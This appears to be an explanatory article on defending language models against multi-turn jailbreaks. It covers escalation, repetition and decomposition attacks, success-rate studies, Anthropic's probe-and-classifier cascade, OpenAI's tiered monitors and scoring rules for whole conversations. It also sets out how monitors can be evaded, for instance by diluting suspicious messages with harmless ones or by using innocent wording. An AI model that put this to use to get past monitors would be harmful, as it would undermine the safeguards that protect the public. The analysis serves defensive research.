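# Combining offline conversation analysis with real-time scoring against sustained attacks on language models

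## What is a sustained attack, and what can a monitor see?

Companies that offer language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or defrauding somebody. This training sometimes fails. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Providers therefore use monitors as well. *Real-time scoring* rates a message or a reply before or while the user receives the reply, so that the provider can still block it. *Offline analysis* examines stored conversations after the replies have gone out. A real-time monitor usually has to work within a fraction of a second and without the messages the user has yet to write. Offline analysis can use the complete conversation and take as much time as the provider will pay for, but it comes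 too late to stop the replies it examines. Providers that run both hope that each will make up for the other's limits, chiefly against attackers who take their time.

A *message*, which many papers call a turn, is one contribution by the user or the model. An *exchange* is a user message and the model's reply, read together with the conversation so far. A *session* is one conversation from first message to last. A *sustained attack* is a jailbreak attempt that needs several messages.

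Most monitors are built around a *classifier*, a model that rates text as harmful or harmless, typically with a number, say between 0 and 1. The provider picks a *threshold*, and the monitor flags whatever scores at or above it. *Recall* is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless messages or sessions that it flags. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tested a scoring rule for whole conversations with a threshold of 0.7. The rule flagged 534 of 588 attack conversations, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.2%. If the threshold is lowered, both rates either rise or stay the same.

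Even with a false positive rate of 1.2%, most flags can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose that one session in a thousand is an attack (an invented figure). Out of a million sessions, Corll's rule would flag about 908 of the 1,000 attacks, along with about 12,000 harmless sessions, so only about 7% of the flagged sessions would be attacks. In Corll's test set, where attacks made up more than 5% of the conversations, 82% of the flagged conversations were attacks.

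The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. It is not simply one minus the monitor's recall, because the model may refuse a request that the monitor missed. Researchers sometimes report it for a model alone and sometimes for a model with all its monitors running, and the two numbers are not comparable.

### Escalation, repetition, decomposition

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a new detective novel and forbids it to reveal who stole the painting. A reader who wants the thief's name can try to get it in several ways.

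The reader could first ask about the country house where the story takes place, then about the guests, and then which of them behaves oddly at dinner. The reader could then point to the chatbot's answer and ask what that guest was hiding. This is *escalation*, which means moving step by step from harmless requests to a harmful one, with each step building on the last reply.

A blunter reader asks for the thief's name immediately, and the chatbot refuses. The reader rephrases the request as a riddle, then as a crossword clue, then asks in Portuguese, and then poses as the book's editor. This is *repetition*, trying variants of the same request until one succeeds.

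The reader can also learn the thief's name without ever mentioning the thief. Seven guests slept in the house, so the reader asks where each one was at midnight, in seven separate questions, and works out the name by elimination. This is *decomposition*, splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the attack literature, sorts published methods by how the attacker organises a harmful aim. An attacker may steer the dialogue gradually, keep the aim fixed while refining the strategy, run several conversations in parallel and learn from each, or split the aim across sessions that have no visible connection. A method can have several of these labels, which seems right because real attacks mix the approaches. For example, a patient attacker who meets a refusal halfway through an escalation will often rephrase and carry on.

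The three forms leave different traces. In an escalation, the late messages may look bad on their own, but by then the earlier replies have already given the attacker something to build on. A decomposition may contain no bad message. In repetition, the harmful request is often explicit every time, so a classifier that rates single messages gets many chances to catch it, but the attacker needs only one miss. If a classifier flags 95% of variants and its misses are independent, the chance that it flags all of 20 variants is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so at least one gets past it about 64% of the time. A classifier without memory rates that variant without considering the many flags the same user has just set off.

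### How much a monitor reads, and when it acts

How much text a monitor reads and when it acts are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse because the best-known designs vary both at once. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three scopes: the current message and its immediate context, the full history of one session, and several sessions that the provider can link. The grid below divides these scopes more finely and adds timing.

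| What the monitor reads | Acts before delivery | Acts after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Per-message scoring | Spot checks of single messages |
| One exchange | Classifier that rates the reply in context as the model writes it | Later review of single replies |
| One session | Running score, updated with every message | Offline session analysis |
| One account | Stricter threshold for a user with a record | Warning, restriction or ban |
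| All traffic | Comparison of new messages with known attack patterns | Search for similar conversations across users |

Per-message scoring is in the top left corner. Offline session analysis is lower down in the right-hand column, because it reads more and acts later. Real-time monitors with memory are between the two. They keep a *running score*, a risk estimate for the session that changes with every message, and can still block the next reply.

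A session consists of messages m₁ to m_T. When message m_t arrives, a per-message monitor computes a score from m_t alone. A monitor with a running score computes R_t from the previous score R_(t−1) and m_t, so earlier messages can affect the result. Offline analysis uses the complete list m₁ to m_T. In the detective example, the question about the first guest's whereabouts at midnight looks like idle curiosity when it arrives, even if the monitor has stored every earlier message. It becomes suspicious around the fourth such question, and only a monitor that can go back over the session can then reinterpret it as part of a plan. A running score also loses information. A value of 0.4 after six messages does not record which message raised it or whether two of them belong together.

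Time pressure also limits real-time monitors. Corll estimates that having another language model judge each request adds 100 to 500 milliseconds of delay, as well as cost, so many real-time monitors use something faster and cheaper. An exchange classifier is the more thorough kind of real-time monitor because it also rates the model's reply before the user receives it. Offline analysis can take longer because no user is waiting for it. It cannot take back a reply, but its findings can lead to an *account action* (a warning, restriction or ban applied to the user) or to a better real-time monitor. The two bottom rows of the grid matter when an attacker opens a new session or account for each part of the task, because a monitor confined to one session cannot put those parts together.

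### How often sustained attacks succeed

For years researchers mostly tested defences with single messages. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) showed how much those tests missed in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to test four defences applied to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The red teamers used an ordinary chat window and had no access to the model's internals. For each of 240 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench test set, up to three people tried independently to elicit it, with at most 30 minutes each. A human reviewer and then a language model checked the claimed successes.

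The human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the behaviours against defences that automated single-message attacks had reportedly broken less than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any of them broke it. The humans still did better, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defences where this comparison was possible. On the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, the humans succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours, while its developers had reported 0% for every automated attack. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The published collection holds 537 successful conversations with 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

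This result is now dated, and it doesn't isolate the effect of extra messages, because human attackers replaced automated ones at the same time as conversations replaced single prompts. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates. They also didn't add a filter or guard model around the defended model, so the result is about trained refusal, which a monitor is meant to back up.

Cisco's tests of 2026 are larger and much more recent. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, put 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI through both kinds of test. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. The multi-message part consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Chang's reason for the design, as she put it in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks,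 Cisco finds* (2026), is that "real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal". Success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91% with single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% with several. Eight of the models show the range:

| Model | Success, single message | Success, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
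| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The most relevant results for a provider with good refusal training are those for models that look nearly perfect in single-message tests. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose ninefold, from under 3% with single messages to almost 25% with multiple messages, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from about 2% to 11%. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) found multi-message success rates 2 to 10 times the single-message ones, with a maximum of 92.78%.

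Amazon's three Nova models showed a large gap in the opposite direction. Nova 2 Lite failed a third of the single prompts but had the lowest multi-message rate of all the models. The gap should therefore be interpreted with care, and Conley and Chang describe their comparison as descriptive, not causal. If a conversation were just a single prompt with extra tries, the chance of at least one success could not go down. But Cisco counts individual attacks, about 4.8 per conversation, rather than conversations with at least one success. The share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be higher than the 11% reported for Claude Opus 4.5.

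Small differences between models also mean little. There were about 466 multi-message attacks per model on average, so the margin of error at the low end of the table is roughly three percentage points either way. It is probably larger, because attacks in the same conversation are not independent.

Cisco tested base models, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have, and its researchers chose prompts partly because they were hard. The percentages therefore don't show how often real users succeed against a monitored service. The evidence on finished chatbots is thinner. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers bypassed the restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages and obtained information about biological weapons.

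### Does the attacker climb, or just keep trying?

None of these success rates tells a provider what its monitor should look for. One answer comes from Yang and colleagues, whose result Corll reports. They found that jailbreaks over many messages are roughly equivalent to drawing again and again from single-message attacks, and that success follows the curve

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

Here S(k) is the share of attacks that have succeeded after k attempts. A is the ceiling that this share approaches as the attacker keeps trying. B is how far below A the curve starts, so S(0) = A − B. The larger the constant c, the fewer attempts it takes to get near the ceiling.

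Plain retrying produces exactly this curve if a share A of harmful requests can be broken and every attempt on one of those succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. The share broken after k attempts is then A·(1 − (1 − p)^k), which is the formula above with B equal to A and c equal to −ln(1 − p). With invented values of A = 0.8 and p = 0.25, success is 20% after one attempt, 61% after five, 75% after ten and just under 80% after twenty. Here the first attempts add the most, whereas pure escalation should produce a curve that is flat at the start, while the attacker is still asking harmless questions, and steep later on. The fit is therefore some evidence against pure escalation, but three adjustable constants will fit many curves that rise and level off, so the comparison with repeated single-message attacks is stronger evidence than the shape.

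If sustained attacks succeed mainly through retrying, a monitor should look for persistence. It can count refusals, flagged messages and near-copies of earlier requests, and their order hardly matters. Cutting off the attempts also directly limits k. In the invented example, ending the session after two attempts holds success to 35%. If attacks succeed mainly through escalation, counting won't help much, because there may be nothing to count until the last step. The monitor then has to track where the conversation is heading, which requires interpreting the text. Corll interprets Yang and colleagues' finding to mean that persistence is the primary signal.

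Other work supports this up to a point. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated attack methods under equal limits on messages, retries and sampled strategies. Some methods lost much of their advantage, so reported success partly reflects how much search the attacker was allowed. The evidence from human attackers is harder to interpret. In the 2024 study, 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message, but this figure does not separate the two accounts, since someone who rephrases after a refusal has also sent more than one. The red teamers' labels suggest that both accounts are partly right. One tactic that succeeded against all four defences consisted entirely of coaxing the model over several messages, and another was asking directly.

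Li, Wulianghai and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which they gave attacks matched increases in conversation length and number of queries. Neither explained success as well as how deliberately the attacker had organised the aim across messages. This is evidence against the view that sustained attacks succeed only through repeated tries, since attacks with equal numbers of queries should then have done about equally well.

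Averages may also hide large differences between techniques. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorise payments, compared single-message and multi-message attacks by technique. In one family, which relied on forged receipts, 1 of 2,184 single-message attempts succeeded, compared with 112 of 2,183 multi-message attempts. In the six other families, extra messages made almost no difference, and none had more than 13 successes in either setting. The benchmark covers one narrow domain and counts payments carried out, not refusals, but the same could well hold for chatbots. Extra messages may help a few techniques enormously and the rest hardly at all, in which case the overall rate would depend on which techniques the testers included.

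The retry finding is probably a fair description of many automated attacks on average, but it is a risky basis for a monitor that looks only for persistence, as Corll's own results show. The rule that caught 90.8% of the attack conversations works by matching suspicious phrases, and Corll had assembled most of the attack conversations from sentences containing such phrases. Its recall was 0% on two further collections, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering, both in deliberately innocent language. Corll treats these attacks as out of scope, arguing that phrase matching cannot follow where a topic is heading and that a language model has to read the conversation to do so.

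## How well does real-time scoring stop harmful exchanges?

Anthropic and OpenAI have language models read conversations in progress. This avoids the weakness of phrase matching, but a model that reads everything is expensive, so much of the published engineering is about getting the same protection from less reading. Anthropic's design is better documented. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and how well it resisted paid attackers. The design covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't carry over to fraud or malware.

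Constitutional classifiers are named after the "constitution" used to train them, a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with (such as college chemistry homework) and what it may not (such as making the most strictly controlled chemicals). Anthropic writes the rules and generates artificial training conversations from them. The first generation, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. Anthropic reports that it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%.

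### Reading the reply together with the question

If the detective chatbot replies "the gardener", the reply is harmless when the reader asked who found the empty picture frame, but it gives away the ending when the reader asked who took the painting. A classifier that reads only replies has to give both the same score. A classifier that reads only the user's message can miss its purpose, which may not be recognisable until the model starts to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit both weaknesses in the first-generation system.

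They replaced the separate filters with an *exchange classifier*, which rates the user's message and then the reply in the context of the conversation. It rates the reply in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model produces them. The system stores its earlier computations so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch. The classifier needed no special training. The team took one built for user messages and gave it the replies as well.

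Human red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Reading both sides of the exchange probably explains much of the improvement, but some of it may come from using a more capable model to read the replies. The older design checked replies with a smaller model than it used for messages, while the exchange classifier used the larger model for both. The larger model also made the new design about 50% more expensive to run.

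Two attacks that got past the old system also made Claude Opus 4 less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other, where guessing would give about 25%. An attacker who gets past the monitor may therefore get poor answers, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

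### One exchange, step by step

The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a *cascade*. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything, including a student's question about how a disinfectant kills bacteria, and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more.

As Claude writes its answer, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The cheap classifier is a *probe*, which multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

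z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t contains the activations from all the model's layers at token t, and w and b are learned in training. The result z_t is a *logit*, a score that can be any real number and converts to a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 2 to about 88% and −4 to about 2%.

The probe adds almost no computation because Claude already has to compute the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

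A single token can produce a freak score, so the system smooths the scores with an exponential moving average, which in its standard form is

s_t = (1 − λ) · s_(t−1) + λ · z_t

where λ sets how much the newest token counts. With an invented λ of 0.1 and an average that has settled at −4, one stray token with a logit of 8 lifts the average only to −2.8, and it sinks again afterwards. If the tokens turn persistently suspicious, with logits of 4 each, the average rises above zero at the seventh token. The smoothing therefore delays detection by a few words in return for fewer false alarms. The system needs to store only one number from token to token.

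If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as text. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the technical vocabulary in the student's exchange raises the probe's score to 2, while the second classifier gives the exchange −4 because it resembles ordinary coursework. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or about 33%. The real threshold is not public, but if it were 50%, the student would get the whole answer.

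Out of a million exchanges, this system would send about 55,000 to the second classifier and refuse about 500. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flags go through after the second check. The probe can therefore flag exchanges readily, because its false alarms use computing time but users don't notice them.

Training the probe posed a problem of its own. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is complete. Imagine two exchanges with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary training rule penalises the probe equally at every token, and so pushes its estimate for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token by

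w_t = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ exp(s_u / τ)

where s is the smoothed score (in training, a plain average over 16 tokens), the sum runs over all scored tokens u in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, provided its score rises once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty, which fits a system where one flag cuts off the rest of the reply. Both the weighting and the smoothing lowered the attack success rate, and using them together lowered it further.

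### Why combine a probe with a classifier?

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. Together they still miss 10% if they miss the same attacks, but only 1% if their misses are independent. Real monitors are somewhere in between, and two classifiers that read the same text after similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues checked this on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used in training. They compared how different monitors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than two text classifiers of different sizes did. The probe had learned from the same kind of data, and its training labels came from another text classifier. The lower agreement therefore probably arises because the probe works from the protected model's processing of the words rather than from the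 words themselves.

Averaging the logits makes use of this. If the classifier rates an attack as more likely harmless than harmful (−1) but the probe rates it as very likely harmful (3), the weighted average is 1.2, or about a 77% probability of harm. Averaging can also cancel a false alarm from one of them, as with the student. In the tests, the probe combined with the small classifier let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers that needed more compute. The team chose the weights for this comparison on the test data itself, which makes the result look a little better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

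The cascade limits this benefit, however, because the second classifier runs only on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on. Its independent errors don't help against an attack that keeps the probe below its threshold. Everything outside that 5.5% depends on the probe, and Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal state much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but the 7,000 exchanges came from a fixed collection, so they can't show how the probe fares against attackers who adapt to it. The live tests with human attackers are better evidence of that.

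### What the red teamers found

Anthropic ran those tests as a bounty programme, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants received eight forbidden questions and looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a domain without being redesigned for each. Language models graded the answers against a list of key details. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer, and an attack was classed as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained such answers to more than five of the eight questions.

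Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems this way. The two-stage cascade was an intermediate version that used a small text classifier instead of the probe.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
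| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it read every exchange while the second read only about 10% of them. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, and replacing its classifier with a probe removed nearly all of that. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with this system would take roughly 1% extra compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

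The evidence on security is good but less precise than it looks in the table. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that obtained all eight answers at the required level of detail, whereas four attacks had done so against the oldest system. But one vulnerability is a very small count. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three systems that read whole exchanges had eight vulnerabilities in total in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system that didn't. These totals support reading whole exchanges more firmly than they support any ranking among the three systems.

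Other things also changed between the tests. The four systems guarded three different Claude models, and a newer model may refuse more on its own. Cunningham and colleagues argue, for the first comparison, that this matters little because the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. Halfway through, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading lists, and moved reward money from partial attacks to universal ones. The samples should have made attacks easier. The new rewards could have raised or lowered the count, since they encouraged universal attacks but gave participants less reason to submit an attack that answered six of the eight questions.

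The rate in the table counts reusable methods found per thousand attempts, so it is not an attack success rate. A low rate means that such methods are hard to discover, but once somebody has found one, it can work repeatedly until the provider blocks it.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, meaning a single attack that obtained all eight answers at the required level of detail. But a footnote in the paper reports that expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Universal jailbreaks could well exist for the final system too, whose published result comes from the bounty programme. The programme is better read as an estimate of how much work a skilled outsider needs than as proof that no attack exists. Cunningham and colleagues also report that software bugs in the surrounding infrastructure sometimes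 worked as jailbreaks, which a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also starts with a check that uses little computation and follows it with a more thorough one, but its first check serves a different purpose. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the first tier checked only whether the content concerned biology. If it did, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, compared the reply with a list of threat categories and determined whether the user could see it. The two tiers covered all traffic for the GPT-5 reasoning models, including user messages, the results of tools such as web search, and final replies.

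This first tier can be simple because it only has to recognise a topic, which is easier than recognising an intention. But it also sends every biology student's harmless homework to the computationally intensive second tier. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm from the start, so it can let most homework through without a second check. Detecting harm is harder than recognising a topic, though, and the probe has to do it with less computing.

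OpenAI published test results for both tiers. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category.

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous from other biology content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls, which gives about 80%, is not a valid way to estimate how much dangerous content the whole system catches. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so recall on ordinary attacks should be higher. The precision figures reflect a choice to catch as much as possible while accepting more false alarms. On the hard set, about one flag in three was wrong.

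The red-team results are more encouraging. On a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, participants made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 reports of success, just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups, reviewed ten from each, and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It judged the other two to be grading errors. In a separate campaign, 19 people with biology doctorates reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. Three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked these too. These are OpenAI's own judgements about what its monitor would have done, which are weaker evidence than blocks observed during the attacks.

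The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more help than an outside attacker would, because it could study the monitor's design and written reasoning as well as OpenAI's content policy. It found several ways around the model's own refusals, and one of them also got past every layer of monitoring. OpenAI was still fixing that gap when it published the card.

By September 2026, OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's approach while keeping the two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. Its first tier now includes classifiers that read the model's activations, alongside an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the second tier. This rule catches more than Anthropic's weighted average would, because a low score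 from one classifier can't offset a flag from another at this stage, but it also sends more harmless material to the second tier.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to pause replies in higher-risk cases, a method it introduced with GPT-5.6. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while it runs a separate check. The reply then either resumes or stops for good. Monitoring during generation may let part of a harmful reply reach the user before the monitor reacts, a weakness that the pause addresses. The fixed-data tests of Anthropic's probe counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the reply at any point, even near the end, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attacker's success.

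Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get round the policy and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's internal testers did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. These testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, so their success fits the pattern in Anthropic's footnote and the British institute's tests, in which people with more access, time or automation find attacks that other testers miss.

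### What blocking costs harmless users

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one query in 2,000 gets blocked, or about one every hundred days for someone who sends 20 messages a day. That is an average, and the blocks don't fall evenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so chemists and biologists are probably blocked much more often than people who want help with a cover letter.

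The reported drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The final figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system rates real traffic without acting on its verdicts, while the team measured the others in their first week of real use. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of all queries that the system wrongly refuses, rather than a false positive rate.

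OpenAI has accepted more disruption to legitimate use as its models have become more capable. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says its Sol model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The safeguards also block harmless users, so ChatGPT lets them retry the request on a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

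In an outside test, SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, gave guarded versions of both models a set of requests they should refuse and a set they should answer.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests that got an answer fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The monitors account for only part of these changes. The test covered the model and its safeguards together, and Astra also refused slightly more harmless requests than Sol in OpenAI's own biology evaluation, which left out the monitors. SecureBio's harmful set also covers more than the help with weapons that the strictest blocks are for, and SecureBio has noted that the answers that got through vary a lot in how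 dangerous they are.

### The fifty-first flag

An exchange classifier reads the conversation so far, so it can recognise some escalations within a session. But it classifies only the current exchange, and in the published design it doesn't use its earlier results to make the next decision. The moving average doesn't carry those results forward either, because it runs over tokens, and in training the team smoothed over only 16 of them, which is shorter than many sentences.

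People who attacked GPT-5 through Gray Swan's platform were blocked once every four messages on average. At that rate, someone who sends 200 messages would be blocked about fifty times. If that person then tries another variant in a new session, an exchange classifier applies the same threshold as it would to a new user's first message, despite the earlier blocks. A running score could include earlier blocks within a session, and the provider could use blocks from multiple sessions to decide whether to act against the account.

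Both companies already rely on this kind of evidence outside the verdict. OpenAI runs separate systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. After the British institute's successful attack on GPT-5, OpenAI defended the model by arguing that anyone developing such a jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. When Anthropic counted the attempts in its bounty programme, it included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who might be using the programme for something other than red teaming. That threshold is a hundred times the final system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

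## How can message scores be added up over a conversation?

A monitor needs a rule for combining message scores into one running score, so that earlier flags still count. An average can't measure persistence, even if it gives more weight to recent messages.

### Why an average fails

Suppose a classifier gives every message in a conversation a score of 0.5, and the monitor blocks at 0.7. After one message the average is 0.5. After twenty it is still 0.5, although the user has by then sent twenty suspicious messages. Corll proves that giving some messages more weight makes no difference. If message i has the score s_i and the weight w_i, the weighted average is

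Σ(w_i · s_i) / Σ w_i

and if every message has the same score s, this becomes

s · Σ w_i / Σ w_i = s

for any weights and any number of messages. With unequal scores, the average still can't exceed the highest of them, so messages that each stay below the threshold never cross it together. An average can even be worse than no memory at all. If nine messages score 0 and the tenth scores 0.9, a per-message monitor blocks the tenth, while the plain average is 0.09.

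Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attacks, with weights rising from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last. In five of the attacks, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, but the average was still between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Starting from the highest score

Corll's replacement takes the highest message score and adds to it:

score = highest + 0.45 · (share of messages that match) + 0.15 · (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

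The maximum is 1, and the monitor blocks at 0.7. The message scores come from phrase matching. A message gets 0.5 if it tries to give the model a new role, 0.4 if it plants an instruction for later use, 0.3 if it claims that somebody has given permission, and 0.3 if it probes how far the model would go. A message that matches several categories gets the sum of their scores. The third term raises the score for variety, on the theory that somebody who tries several tactics is probably doing so on purpose.

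| Message scores | Highest | Persistence | Variety | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | Passes |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | Blocked |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (one category) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Blocked |

The last conversation is the one that an average would have left at 0.5.

There are two bonuses. Scores that rise over at least three messages in a row add 0.2. Near-duplicate messages add 0.7, enough to reach the threshold without other evidence, because Corll considers retrying the main sign of a sustained attack. Two messages count as near-duplicates if more than half of their three-word sequences appear in both, and the bonus requires three such pairs in a row. This rule catches only repetition with little rewording. The reader who asks for the thief's name as a riddle, then as a crossword clue,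 then in Portuguese repeats almost no three-word sequences. The rule also ignores messages of fewer than 20 tokens, such as "Who stole the painting?"

The persistence term also has a weakness, because it uses the share of suspicious messages and not their number. A conversation of forty messages at 0.5 gets the same score as one of four, 0.95, and harmless messages lower the share. If an attacker's suspicious messages all score 0.5 and belong to one category, the conversation scores below 0.7 as long as they make up less than 44% of it. With two harmless messages for every suspicious one, the conversation scores 0.65, however long the attack continues.

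This dilution explains some of the misses in Corll's test, in which the formula failed to flag 54 of the 588 attacks. Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from 5,529 suspicious sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. Of these, 179 repeated one category, 300 mixed several and 100 escalated after a harmless opening. In 15 of the missed attacks, all escalations, the harmless opening had lowered the share of matches. The other 39 contained only low-weight phrases, which did not appear in every message.

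The artificial construction also makes the result sensitive to one setting. When Corll raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. A conversation in which every message scores 0.3 gets 0.675 with the first factor and exactly 0.7 with the second, so many identical-looking attacks crossed the threshold at once. Real attackers are less uniform, so recall would probably change more gradually in a real collection. Corll reports tuning the settings on separate data, but the tuning plot covers the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test and gives the same results at the chosen setting. The two sets may therefore overlap, in which case the published figures make the method look somewhat better than it is.

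All 121 false positives came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and involved role-play, talk about what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures. Better phrase lists would fix some of these. Recall was zero on two collections of innocently worded attacks, and no way of adding up scores would have helped, because every message in them scored zero.

### The cumulative sum test

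Statisticians have an older rule for this problem. E. S. Page published the *cumulative sum test* in 1954 for continuous inspection, where a small lasting change matters more than one odd measurement. Applied to messages, it is

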